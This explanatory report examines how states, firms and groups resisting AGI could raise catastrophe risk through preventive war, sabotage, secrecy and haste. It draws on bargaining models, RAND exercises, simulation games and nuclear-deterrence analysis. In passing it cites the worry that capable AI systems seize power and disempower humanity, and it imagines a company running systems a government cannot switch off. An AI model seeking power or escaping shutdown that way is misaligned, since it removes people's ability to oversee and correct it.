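# How resistance by existing powers to a transformative technology could raise the risk of catastrophe

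## Who the incumbents are and how resistance could lead to catastrophe

New technologies can change who holds power, so people who already hold it have a reason to oppose them. In the nineteenth century, while Britain and the United States built industry and railways, the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industry, and at first even railways, although industry would have enlarged the economies they taxed. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) attribute this resistance to what they call the political replacement effect, a ruler's fear that innovation will make him easier to replace.

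That refusal kept two empires behind their neighbours. The same motive could do far more damage when a technology affects the balance of power between nuclear-armed states, and since 2024 several writers on security have raised this worry about artificial intelligence. If a government saw a rival about to pull far ahead in AI, it might try to catch up, strike a deal, or wreck the rival's computers, and this last response could lead to catastrophe.

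### Incumbents, resistance and shifts of power

An incumbent is a government, firm, profession or social group that holds power or income under existing arrangements. Examples include the landowners of tsarist Russia and a software company with a dominant product. A transformative technology is one that could change who holds economic or military power across a society or between states. Resistance is any action an incumbent takes to stop, slow or destroy a technology that threatens its position, or to deny it to others.

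The power-seekers in this report are human institutions acting to keep or extend the power they have. Writers on AI mostly use "power-seeking" to describe machines. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes the usual worry that highly capable AI systems will acquire power and then use it to kill or disempower humanity.

A power shift is a change in what each side could win by fighting. Suppose two states dispute a province, and each has an even chance of taking it by force. One of them then builds a weapon that raises its chance to nine in ten, so the other's chance drops to one in ten, even though the border has not moved. If the other state sees the weapon coming, it may consider a preventive war, an attack now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

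Most of the recent literature on this subject concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some writers expect AGI to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Even the United States after the Cold War fell short of this standard, Bales observes, because other nations and corporations could still check its actions.

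### Six ways to resist

Incumbents' responses run from persuasion to war. The examples in the table are invented or generic, and a real campaign often mixes several methods.

| Response | A government | A firm | An interest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Presses its allies to support an international ban | Asks ministers for rules that a new competitor cannot meet | Taxi drivers campaign against ride-hailing apps |
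| Legal blocking | Refuses permits for a railway | Sues over patents to keep a product off the market | Residents win a court order against a data centre |
| Denial of inputs | Forbids the export of advanced chips to a rival | Buys up a supplier's whole output | Dockers refuse to unload new machines |
| Takeover | Nationalises a laboratory | Buys the start-up that threatens it | Doctors win the sole right to operate diagnostic software |
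| Sabotage | Sends agents to corrupt a rival's software | Pays an insider to damage a competitor's data | Activists break equipment on a building site |
| Military attack | Fires missiles at a rival's data centres | A chartered trading company sends its own troops against a competitor's port | An armed movement shells a power station |

Takeover is hard to place on a scale of how severe resistance is, because an incumbent that takes over a technology wants to have it. States matter most at the violent end of the scale. Trading companies once kept armies, but *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) considered it unlikely that an AI race involving a private corporation could lead directly to armed conflict.

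Several of these methods are already being used against AI data centres. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data-centre applications, according to the trade publication DCD's *Virginia's Loudoun County board votes to pause new data center applications* (2026). In November several hundred activists occupied the site of a planned Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam, according to Digital Journal's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). Some of them damaged the building, and police arrested between 150 and 200 people, according to the Russian trade publication CNews' *Арестованы почти 200 человек, в знак протеста прорвавшихся на площадку ЦОДа Microsoft* (2026).

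Armed forces have gone further and attacked data centres. Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company. Yandex will struggle to replace the American chips inside them, because Russia has lacked access to the most advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

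These events are better evidence of how incumbents could resist AGI than of whether they would. Nobody in these cases is known to have attacked a data centre to stop a rival from reaching AGI. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres, and both wars began for other reasons. The coalition behind the Amsterdam protest complained of fuel prices, an overloaded power grid and delayed housing, and asked for a halt to large projects until governments set stricter rules.

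### From a threat to a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means an event that kills people on the scale of a nuclear war between major powers, or one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The second part follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bales adopts Ord's definition, which covers extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship.

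A war that falls short of catastrophe can still make one more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Ord's term "risk factor" for such events and give great-power war as the standard example, because it could push the countries involved to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

Harm to an incumbent is separate from catastrophe. A tsar who loses his throne or a shipping line that goes bankrupt suffers a real loss, but the rest of the country may be better off. Incumbents have an incentive to describe their own decline as a danger to everyone. They are sometimes right, as when the loser is a nuclear power that would rather fight than submit, so each such claim needs its own evidence.

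For open resistance to end in catastrophe through war, five conditions have to hold:

1. The technology threatens an incumbent's power.
2. The incumbent sees the threat.
3. It has the means to resist, at a price it is willing to pay.
4. No bargain is available that both sides would prefer to a fight and could trust.
5. The struggle involves weapons that can kill on a vast scale.

Each of them can fail. First, a technology may cost an incumbent money without threatening its power. Britain's landed aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of land, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the aristocrats' secure hold on politics. Similarly, the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage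 over a state with well-protected nuclear forces. If he is right, AGI threatens the largest powers less than many people suppose.

Leaders act on what they believe, however, and they may underestimate or overestimate a threat. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume edited at RAND, an American research organisation, points out that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use. Leaders who think this way have no reason to attack. But a government that wrongly expects a rival to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike may act as it would if the expectation were true.

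A little evidence on how beliefs about AGI affect policy advice comes from a series of RAND exercises about its arrival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures. Participants risked nothing by sounding bold, so the exercises are weaker evidence of what a cabinet would do.

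States, at least, have many ways to attack an AI project. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them as possible targets, and the methods he lists include hacking, assassination and long-range missiles. Data centres are hard to defend because they are large and fixed in place, but developers can harden their sites, hide them or spread the work across several.

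An attacker also has to expect retaliation. Mueller treats this as a separate condition, so war requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. But some attacks are hard to deter because they require few resources and the victim may never establish who carried them out.

Even a threatened state that has missiles would usually do better to settle than to attack, because war destroys things both sides value. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) gives a simple case where settlement fails. One state is about to build a superweapon. Its neighbour would rather pay for a promise never to use the weapon than attack now, and both would gain from the deal. But once the weapon exists, nothing forces its owner to keep the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Rulers face the same problem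 at home because, as Acemoglu and Robinson note, nobody can credibly promise to compensate them after they lose power.

Mistrust can lead to a bad outcome even without a superweapon. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. This result depends heavily on the set-up, because a single round leaves out reputation and the chance to reward good behaviour. The paper goes on to model repeated play.

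Most struggles over technology, such as fights over taxi licences, don't involve weapons of mass destruction, and disrupting an AI training run doesn't kill anyone by itself. The danger grows when the parties have nuclear weapons or expect to get something worse. Cotton-Barratt thinks all-out war today would probably be nuclear, and that biological weapons could be even more concerning. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, adds that AI could supply new weapons for a conflict and also raise its stakes by making the future look all-or-nothing to the great powers.

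Since all five conditions must hold, their probabilities multiply. As an illustration, if each had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 in 100. But the conditions are not independent, because one large change can make most of them more likely at once. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, for example, is hard to overlook, justifies expensive countermeasures, and makes the leader's promises harder to trust.

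### Secrecy and haste

Resistance can also do harm without a war. A laboratory that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, and one that expects a ban has a reason to finish before it takes effect. Outsiders then know less about what the laboratory is building, and its own staff have less time to test it. The resulting disaster would be an accident or the misuse of a poorly guarded system.

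Cotton-Barratt thinks that a lasting slowdown of AI would reduce the risk of war, but that a temporary pause could increase it if some states kept working in secret, because progress might be more abrupt after the pause. He accepts that a well-timed pause could help if leaders used it to reach a shared understanding of their situation.

Other writers attribute similar pressures to competition. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, argues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* says that technology competition leads governments to race, suspect their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies. Competition is different from resistance, but the two reinforce each other when a developer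 hurries because it fears being stopped.

Sarah Kreps disagrees about haste. Her chapter argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when governments can only guess at what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. By her reasoning, resistance that merely slows development could prolong the most dangerous years. Brundage would expect those extra years to make accidents less likely. The case for speed depends heavily on whether rivals under pressure would be open with each other, and it looks weak on that point.

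### Four views and the questions between them

There are four competing views of how incumbents could affect the risk of catastrophe. The first is that threatened powers will fight, because a state that expects to be at a rival's mercy may see war now as its best remaining option. The second is that deterrence will keep the peace, whether through nuclear weapons or through the threat of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The third is that bans, delays and controls make a dangerous technology safer by giving people time to learn how to handle it. The fourth is that incumbents will take over the technology, in which case the danger is what they do with it.

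People who hold these views disagree about some questions of fact, including when incumbents resist. Some rulers fought the railways, for example, while others paid for them.

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to start one to protect its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. This reverses the usual picture, in which a state that has fallen behind attacks the leader out of desperation.

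Money alone may not reassure those who stand to lose from AI. Cotton-Barratt recommends early agreements to share the power that AI brings as well as its material benefits, because many people and institutions want power for its own sake and would not accept a generous income instead.

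## The view that threatened powers will fight

One objection to the view that a threatened power will fight is that war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 0.4. Fearon (1995) shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such splits exist under very broad conditions.

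Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from reaching an agreement that both would prefer. A state's hope of gaining from war doesn't explain why it fights, because it could have gained more from a deal, and the absence of a world government doesn't explain it either. People who expect threatened powers to fight answer that a large and fast power shift can leave no agreement that the weakening side could trust.

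### Why bargains fail

Fearon asks why rational governments might fail to settle a dispute without war, and considers private information, prizes that can't be divided, and commitment problems. He sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from war while others suffer the harm, although he thinks both matter in practice.

Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Tsar and his advisers refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's leaders had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But they couldn't convince the Russians, who had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing their war plans would have made winning harder.

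Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, accepts that private information matters but denies that it can explain every war. If it were the only cause, two states that learned enough about each other would always settle. But in 1939, as British leaders became more certain of what Hitler wanted, they became more convinced that they would rather fight than grant it. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, because the fighting often continues for years after each side has learned what the other can do.

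Powell argues that rivals could reach a deal even over a prize that can't be divided, such as a throne or a holy site, by drawing lots for it. If one side has a 70% chance of winning a war, a lottery that gives it the prize 70% of the time offers the same odds without the destruction, so both sides should prefer it. But the loser of the lottery can still go to war, so Powell treats these disputes as commitment problems.

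Fearon explains preventive war in the same way. On his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over the United States, which relied on oil. In Fearon's model, the two governments fight even though they understand each other's motives perfectly, and the declining state doesn't have to think its rival wicked.

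### A model with two periods

A small model shows how this can happen. A declining state A and a rising state B compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, A wins with probability pH, and the winner gets the prize in both periods. If they fight in the second, A wins with a lower probability, pL. War in either period reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB.

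If A attacks now, it can expect 2pH − cA.

If A waits, B can try to buy it off. The most B can hand over in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period B could fight and expect 1 − pL − cB, so it will not settle for less than that, whatever it promised earlier. This leaves at most pL + cB for A. Peace is therefore worth no more than 1 + pL + cB to A, and A attacks if

2pH − cA > 1 + pL + cB.

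| A's chance of winning now (pH) | A's chance later (pL) | Cost of war to each side | Value to A of war now | Value to A of the best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | A attacks |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | Peace |

When A attacks, it expects 1.5 and B expects 0.3, and the fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. If they agreed instead that A would take 80% of the prize in each period, A would get 1.6 and B would get 0.4, so both would be better off. But in the second period B could get 0.7 by fighting, and nothing would make it settle for the agreed 0.2. A foresees this, so it rejects the deal.

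A would not attack if the shift in power were small enough or war costly enough. When war costs each side 0.1, A attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.4. The speed of the shift also matters, because B has a reason to make concessions only while it is still vulnerable. A gets several rounds of good terms if the shift is gradual, but only one if it is sudden.

The short horizon makes the model look more peaceful than it should. Handing over the whole prize for one period is a large concession if there are only two periods, but a small one if the prize lasts for decades. Powell works out the case where the prize lasts indefinitely and war destroys a fraction d of it. If the states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining one attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by an amount Δ such that

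Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of 12 percentage points is enough to cause war. The fall from 0.8 to 0.5 in the table did not lead to war, but under this assumption it would.

Under Powell's formula, however, no power shift is large enough to justify a war that would destroy half the prize or more, because a chance of winning can't fall by more than 100 percentage points. Nuclear retaliation could easily destroy that much. A rational attacker would then strike a nuclear power only if it hoped to keep the war small or escape retaliation.

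### What the model leaves out

In the model, war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account never specifies how fighting removes the commitment problem that caused it. This gap is serious when a technology causes the power shift. An attacker can destroy buildings and equipment, but if the engineers survive and start again, the attack only delays the technology, and 2pH overstates what A gains from it.

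In the model, B also cannot limit its own rise. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains for this reason. Land is easy to hand over, but whether a state could share or restrain an advantage in AI as reliably depends on how credible it can make its promises.

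Keeping the peace costs nothing in the model, but in reality states have to pay for armies. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower, who thought deterrence would work, worried about the cost of staying permanently ahead of the Soviet Union. If the burden had no end, Eisenhower wrote, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. The same reasoning could tempt a state that leads in AI to attack, which fits Burdette and Demelash's suggestion that a state with an AGI monopoly is the more likely attacker.

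A rising state can have its own reasons to attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe powerful states that restrict a weaker state's economic growth because they fear what it will become. If the restrictions hurt enough, the weaker state may fight to escape them, even though its chances of winning are poor and it would grow stronger by waiting if it were unrestricted. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival is one such restriction. On this theory, an incumbent could provoke a war through restrictions that it considers a peaceful alternative to war.

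Laboratory evidence supports the main predictions. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which a rising player made offers and a declining player accepted them or fought. Between the stages, the odds of winning shifted in the rising player's favour. Declining players started fewer wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise. They also fought less often when the players could talk or met repeatedly. Governments can do both, so the one-off version of the game probably exaggerates the danger. But repetition helps only if the loser survives to play again, and a state that feared permanent defeat couldn't count on that.

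Scholars disagree about how often governments have acted on this logic. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Fearon agrees with Levy about 1914. He thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. The model is more convincing as an account of why leaders accept such risks than as a complete explanation of any one war.

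### When the rising state chooses to arm

For most of two decades, according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* in Political Violence at a Glance, political scientists analysed preventive war as a commitment problem between a rising state and a declining one. In the two-period model, the rising state, B, grows stronger without choosing to. Some power shifts happen that way, as when one economy outgrows another. But a government has to choose to build a weapon, and Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that this choice changes the result.

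Suppose A can see everything B does and would attack if B began to arm. If B started a weapons programme, it would pay for it and be attacked before it had a weapon. B therefore doesn't start one, and A has no reason to launch a preventive war. For such a war to happen when B can choose whether to arm, A must also be unsure whether B is arming.

Uncertainty brings the danger back because neither side can follow a fixed policy. If A never attacked without proof, B would arm in secret. If A always attacked on suspicion, B would not arm, so attacking would be pointless. In the model's equilibrium, B therefore sometimes arms, and A sometimes attacks even when it sees no sign of a programme, which means that some of its attacks hit a state that wasn't arming.

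Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection makes preventive war rarer and less often mistaken. An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. In it, arming reduces B's payoff by 0.1, the weapon would be worth 0.6 to B, and war would destroy 0.2. If A has a 50% chance of detecting a programme, war breaks out 75% of the time, and 44% of the wars are mistakes. If A's chance of detection is 80%, war breaks out 64% of the time, and 7% of the wars are mistakes. Above about 83%, B no longer gains from arming, so both the programmes and the wars stop.

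AGI fits this version of the model better than the simple one, because laboratories and governments choose to build it. A rival could therefore deter them in principle, but it would have to know how far they had got, and an AI model's abilities are much harder to observe from abroad than the data centre that trained it. The argument also assumes that the threatened government can stop development. That may be difficult if its private companies are racing each other, and the government itself may not know how close they are to AGI.

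More openness can also increase some risks. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology and can go faster by spending less on safety. If each learns how capable the other is, they compete less when they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they are nearly even. The second effect is stronger when a small lead is likely to decide the race, so a disaster is then more likely if capabilities are public than if they are private. Inspections that prevented a mistaken attack on an AI project could therefore encourage its owner to take more risks with the technology.

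### How the argument applies to AI

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's analysis to an AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates scientific research and technology advances much faster than before. He distinguishes two ways it could lead to all-out war. There may be no peaceful arrangement that every state has an interest in keeping, or one may exist but leaders may fail to find it in time.

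The two-period model describes a world without a peaceful equilibrium. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI could create such a world if a state were about to outmatch the rest of the world easily and had no way to promise restraint. A decisive strategic advantage would also make the costs of war less of a deterrent. In the table, costs of 0.5 each kept the peace partly because B would still give up a good deal to avoid a fight in the second period. If B's new technology will instead let it win with certainty and at no cost, peace is worth only 1 to A and war now is worth 1.1, so A attacks despite the heavy losses. The effect is stronger if the prize lasts indefinitely, and even a war that destroyed most of the prize could then look better than waiting.

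This argument depends on how large the advantage would be, and Fearon himself expects it to be limited against a well-armed nuclear state. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the possibility of a sudden and enormous lead more seriously, and argue that bargaining over shares of a prize poorly describes a technology race whose winner could gain one. If they are right, the usual compromises are less likely to work, because a loser can't count on keeping the share it has agreed to.

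A new weapon could also make striking first more valuable. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell shows that the commitment problem is the same as in preventive war, because a state that holds its fire lets its rival strike first, which shifts the odds in the rival's favour. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 35% to 65%, and war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, no way of dividing it will keep both from attacking. Cotton-Barratt adds that the incentive could appear before the weapon does, because a state that expects its nuclear forces to become vulnerable next year has a reason to act before then.

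Even if a peaceful equilibrium exists, leaders have to recognise it. They could misjudge a technology that is changing every few months, or hold out for terms they wrongly think they can get. Cotton-Barratt also expects faster progress to leave states with more secrets about their own technology. A government might then start a war because it mistakenly believed its rival was about to gain an unbeatable lead. Many leaders would have moral objections to starting a nuclear war, and he hopes this would bias their mistakes towards peace, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on it.

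Self-interested leaders are a different problem, because choosing war may be rational from their own point of view. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war than if it accepts a settlement. Suppose the faction has a 30% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. Its country would win 70% of the time, and war would destroy a fifth of the disputed territory. Whoever rules keeps 90% of what the country has, and the faction out of power gets the rest. War is then worth 46% of the territory's original value to the rulers. A peaceful settlement that gave their country the entire territory would be worth only 34% to them, so no concession by the other side could prevent war.

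AI could remove some of the restraints on leaders like these. Cotton-Barratt suggests that a dictator might hope to rule without other people's support, and so care less that a war was unpopular. Elected leaders might stop believing that elections would decide their future. He offers these possibilities as reasons for concern rather than predictions, and he is unsure how much a takeoff would widen the gap between leaders' interests and their citizens'.

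National pride narrows the range of deals that governments will accept. Some deals would require them to give up some sovereignty, for example by letting an international body supervise AI. Leaders might refuse because they value independence more than safety or fear looking unpatriotic. Cotton-Barratt thinks a frightening and confusing period could strengthen these feelings, but he doesn't claim that pride alone would start a war.

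It is hard to estimate how much all this adds to the danger. Cotton-Barratt points out that the risk of nuclear war in any one year seems low now, so AI can increase it by more than it can reduce it. If the annual risk were 1%, and AI were equally likely to multiply or divide it by ten, the average would be about 5%. The equal chances are an assumption, so the calculation is a good reason to study the question but isn't evidence about AI. He says he has little confidence in any particular estimate. He thinks that if a peaceful settlement exists, failing to find it would be the simpler problem to work on, since better analysis and early agreements could help.

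### When the rising power is inside the state

Powell's argument applies to any two parties, not only states, that divide a continuing stream of benefits, can't make binding promises about the future, and can each act now, at some loss, to secure a share. He shows that the same condition explains what happens in models of coups and civil wars, including some of Acemoglu and Robinson's. A government could be in this position if an AI company, or a state faction controlling advanced AI, were about to outmatch it.

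The company might sincerely offer to pay its taxes and obey the law. But if it later ran systems that the government could neither replace nor switch off, it would have much less reason to keep its word. Today the government can revoke licences, seize computers and arrest executives. If it expects to lose those powers, it has a motive to use them while it still has them.

Acting against a company also harms a government much less than attacking a country does. Suppose a government is 95% sure of winning a confrontation now, and each side's loss from the confrontation would be 0.05. The two-period formula implies that the government should act now if it expects its chance of winning later to fall below 80%. The declining state in the table attacked only if it expected its chance to fall below 40%. A government could therefore have reason to act early even if it expected that it would probably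 win a later confrontation.

However, a company is subject to courts, which can enforce agreements that no one could enforce between states. A government can demand a seat on the board or the right to inspect the company's systems, and it can punish a breach as long as it remains the stronger party. The commitment problem returns only if the company could escape the law altogether. That would take far more than becoming rich or hard to regulate, and most successful firms never come close to it. A government that feared such an escape would often rather own the technology than destroy it.

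Some governments might act earlier, to protect themselves rather than the state. Powell discusses work by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who show that elected leaders may reject investments that would make their country richer if those investments reduce the leaders' chances of re-election. This motive resembles the fear of replacement that Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to tsars, and it gives a ruling party a reason to stop a company that threatens the party but not the state.

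A confrontation between a government and a domestic company would be dangerous mainly because of its side effects. If the company hid its progress for fear of a raid, the government might act on a mistaken suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. If the armed forces split, the dispute could become a civil war in a country with nuclear weapons. Nothing in the model makes that likely, and a government that moved early against an isolated company would probably win without much violence.

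### Simulated races between states and companies

Nobody has observed governments and companies in a real race to AGI, but people have simulated one in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of the game, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling almost 200 hours of play.

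Four teams play the game, two as states and two as multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research among the branches of a fixed technology tree. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then works out all the results at once. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which help determine whether its actions succeed.

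Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Players repeatedly made international agreements, whose robustness was then challenged. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with governments', cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

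The players' agreements are the finding most relevant to the dispute over threatened powers. They count against the idea that a race to AGI leaves nothing to negotiate. A commitment problem would make such agreements fragile, as these were, but so could mistrust, poor information or a wish for an exciting game, and the sessions don't provide enough evidence to separate these causes.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The findings come from structured interviews in which the game's three senior facilitators described patterns they remembered. The game is primarily a teaching tool, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It isn't fully independent of the arguments above, since Cotton-Barratt helped devise the first version in 2017. As in RAND's exercises, the players risk nothing. Because the designers wrote the rules and a facilitator decides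 what happens when the teams' plans conflict, the conclusion that races are dangerous may partly reflect what the designers already believed.

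## The view that deterrence will keep the peace

The case for preventive war assumes that a state on the losing side of a power shift will end up at its rival's mercy. Some scholars think nuclear weapons make this very unlikely. A country that could still destroy its rival's cities after falling far behind in AI would be too dangerous to conquer, so it would have much less reason to start a war to avoid falling behind.

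Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect deterrence to work, but they think a large enough lead in AI could let one state dominate the others. They think rivals can prevent this by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to such a lead.

### How nuclear weapons limit the value of a lead

A second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as two rivals both have one, a nuclear attack by either would be suicidal.

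Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed international politics by removing this step. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. Yet the United States can't safely invade it and has had little success coercing it to stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that even if AGI made a country enormously rich, that country still could not conquer a nuclear power.

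Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make a similar case in an interview that 80000_Hours (2026) published as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. But the United States has limited leverage over the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can respond with moves that raise the risk of nuclear war.

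Nuclear powers can still fight each other. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. This favours a government defending its own survival. It helps less when a government is defending a distant ally or a disputed border, and Fearon accepts that AI could help its owner seize marginal territory.

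In the two-period model, a second-strike capability would limit how much the declining state could lose. If China's leaders expected to keep their country and their regime whatever happened in AI, they could justify a preventive war only by the prospect of smaller losses, such as lost trade and influence. Taiwan is the most dangerous exception, because Beijing might treat it as a vital interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

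### Finding and destroying the weapons

AI might help with each of the three ways an attacker could try to escape retaliation: destroying the other side's weapons, cutting the links between its leaders and its forces, and shooting down whatever it launches.

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where they are. Submarines are the hardest targets because they can stay under water for months, somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. Winter-Levy says AI might combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint traces that people would miss. He doubts this would be enough, partly because the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to confuse them. A single submarine can carry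 up to 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

Missiles on trucks are more exposed. Intelligence agencies have many pictures of them, and AI is well suited to finding a known shape in a mass of satellite images. Winter-Levy thinks AI could reduce the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. But the defender has cheap countermeasures. Lalwani lists netting over roads, dummy trucks, tunnels, and driving at night or under cloud.

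The attacker also has to destroy everything at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worth attempting. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the whole arsenal, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so it needs a prize worth at least (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

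Suppose a defender has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker's chance of success against each is independent of the others. The attacker would lose 1 unit by making the attempt and 100 units if even one launcher retaliated.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Prize needed to justify the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 17,000 |
| 99% | 37% | 176 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 12 |
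| 99.99% | 99% | 2 |

Even an attacker that finds launchers 99% of the time shouldn't attack unless victory is worth far more than the damage it risks. As the success rate rises above 99%, the value of victory needed to justify an attack falls steeply. Deterrence could therefore survive years of improvement in tracking and then weaken quickly.

In practice, unlike in the invented example, the chances would not be independent, because one flaw in the attacker's software might hide every submarine and one breakthrough might reveal them all. The attacker also would not know π. Fearon argues that even an advanced AI could not estimate it reliably, because a first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Lalwani makes the same point by imagining a president whose AI system reports the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president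 would have to trust the report completely before launching hundreds of missiles.

### Command networks and missile defence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the most plausible way for AI to prevent retaliation is a cyberattack on command and control, the systems leaders use to order a launch. Leaders can shelter in bunkers as deep as 700 metres, but they still need working links to their forces. Even if a cyberattack didn't disable those links permanently, it could delay the response long enough for the attacker to destroy more weapons.

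Some countries have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British prime ministers write a "letter of last resort" that tells submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to make retaliation possible after its leaders were dead. An attacker also can't test malware on a real nuclear network without risking an accidental war. Fearon recommends separating these networks from the internet more rigorously. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the networks, but he suspects nuclear weapons would then be far from the world's worst problem.

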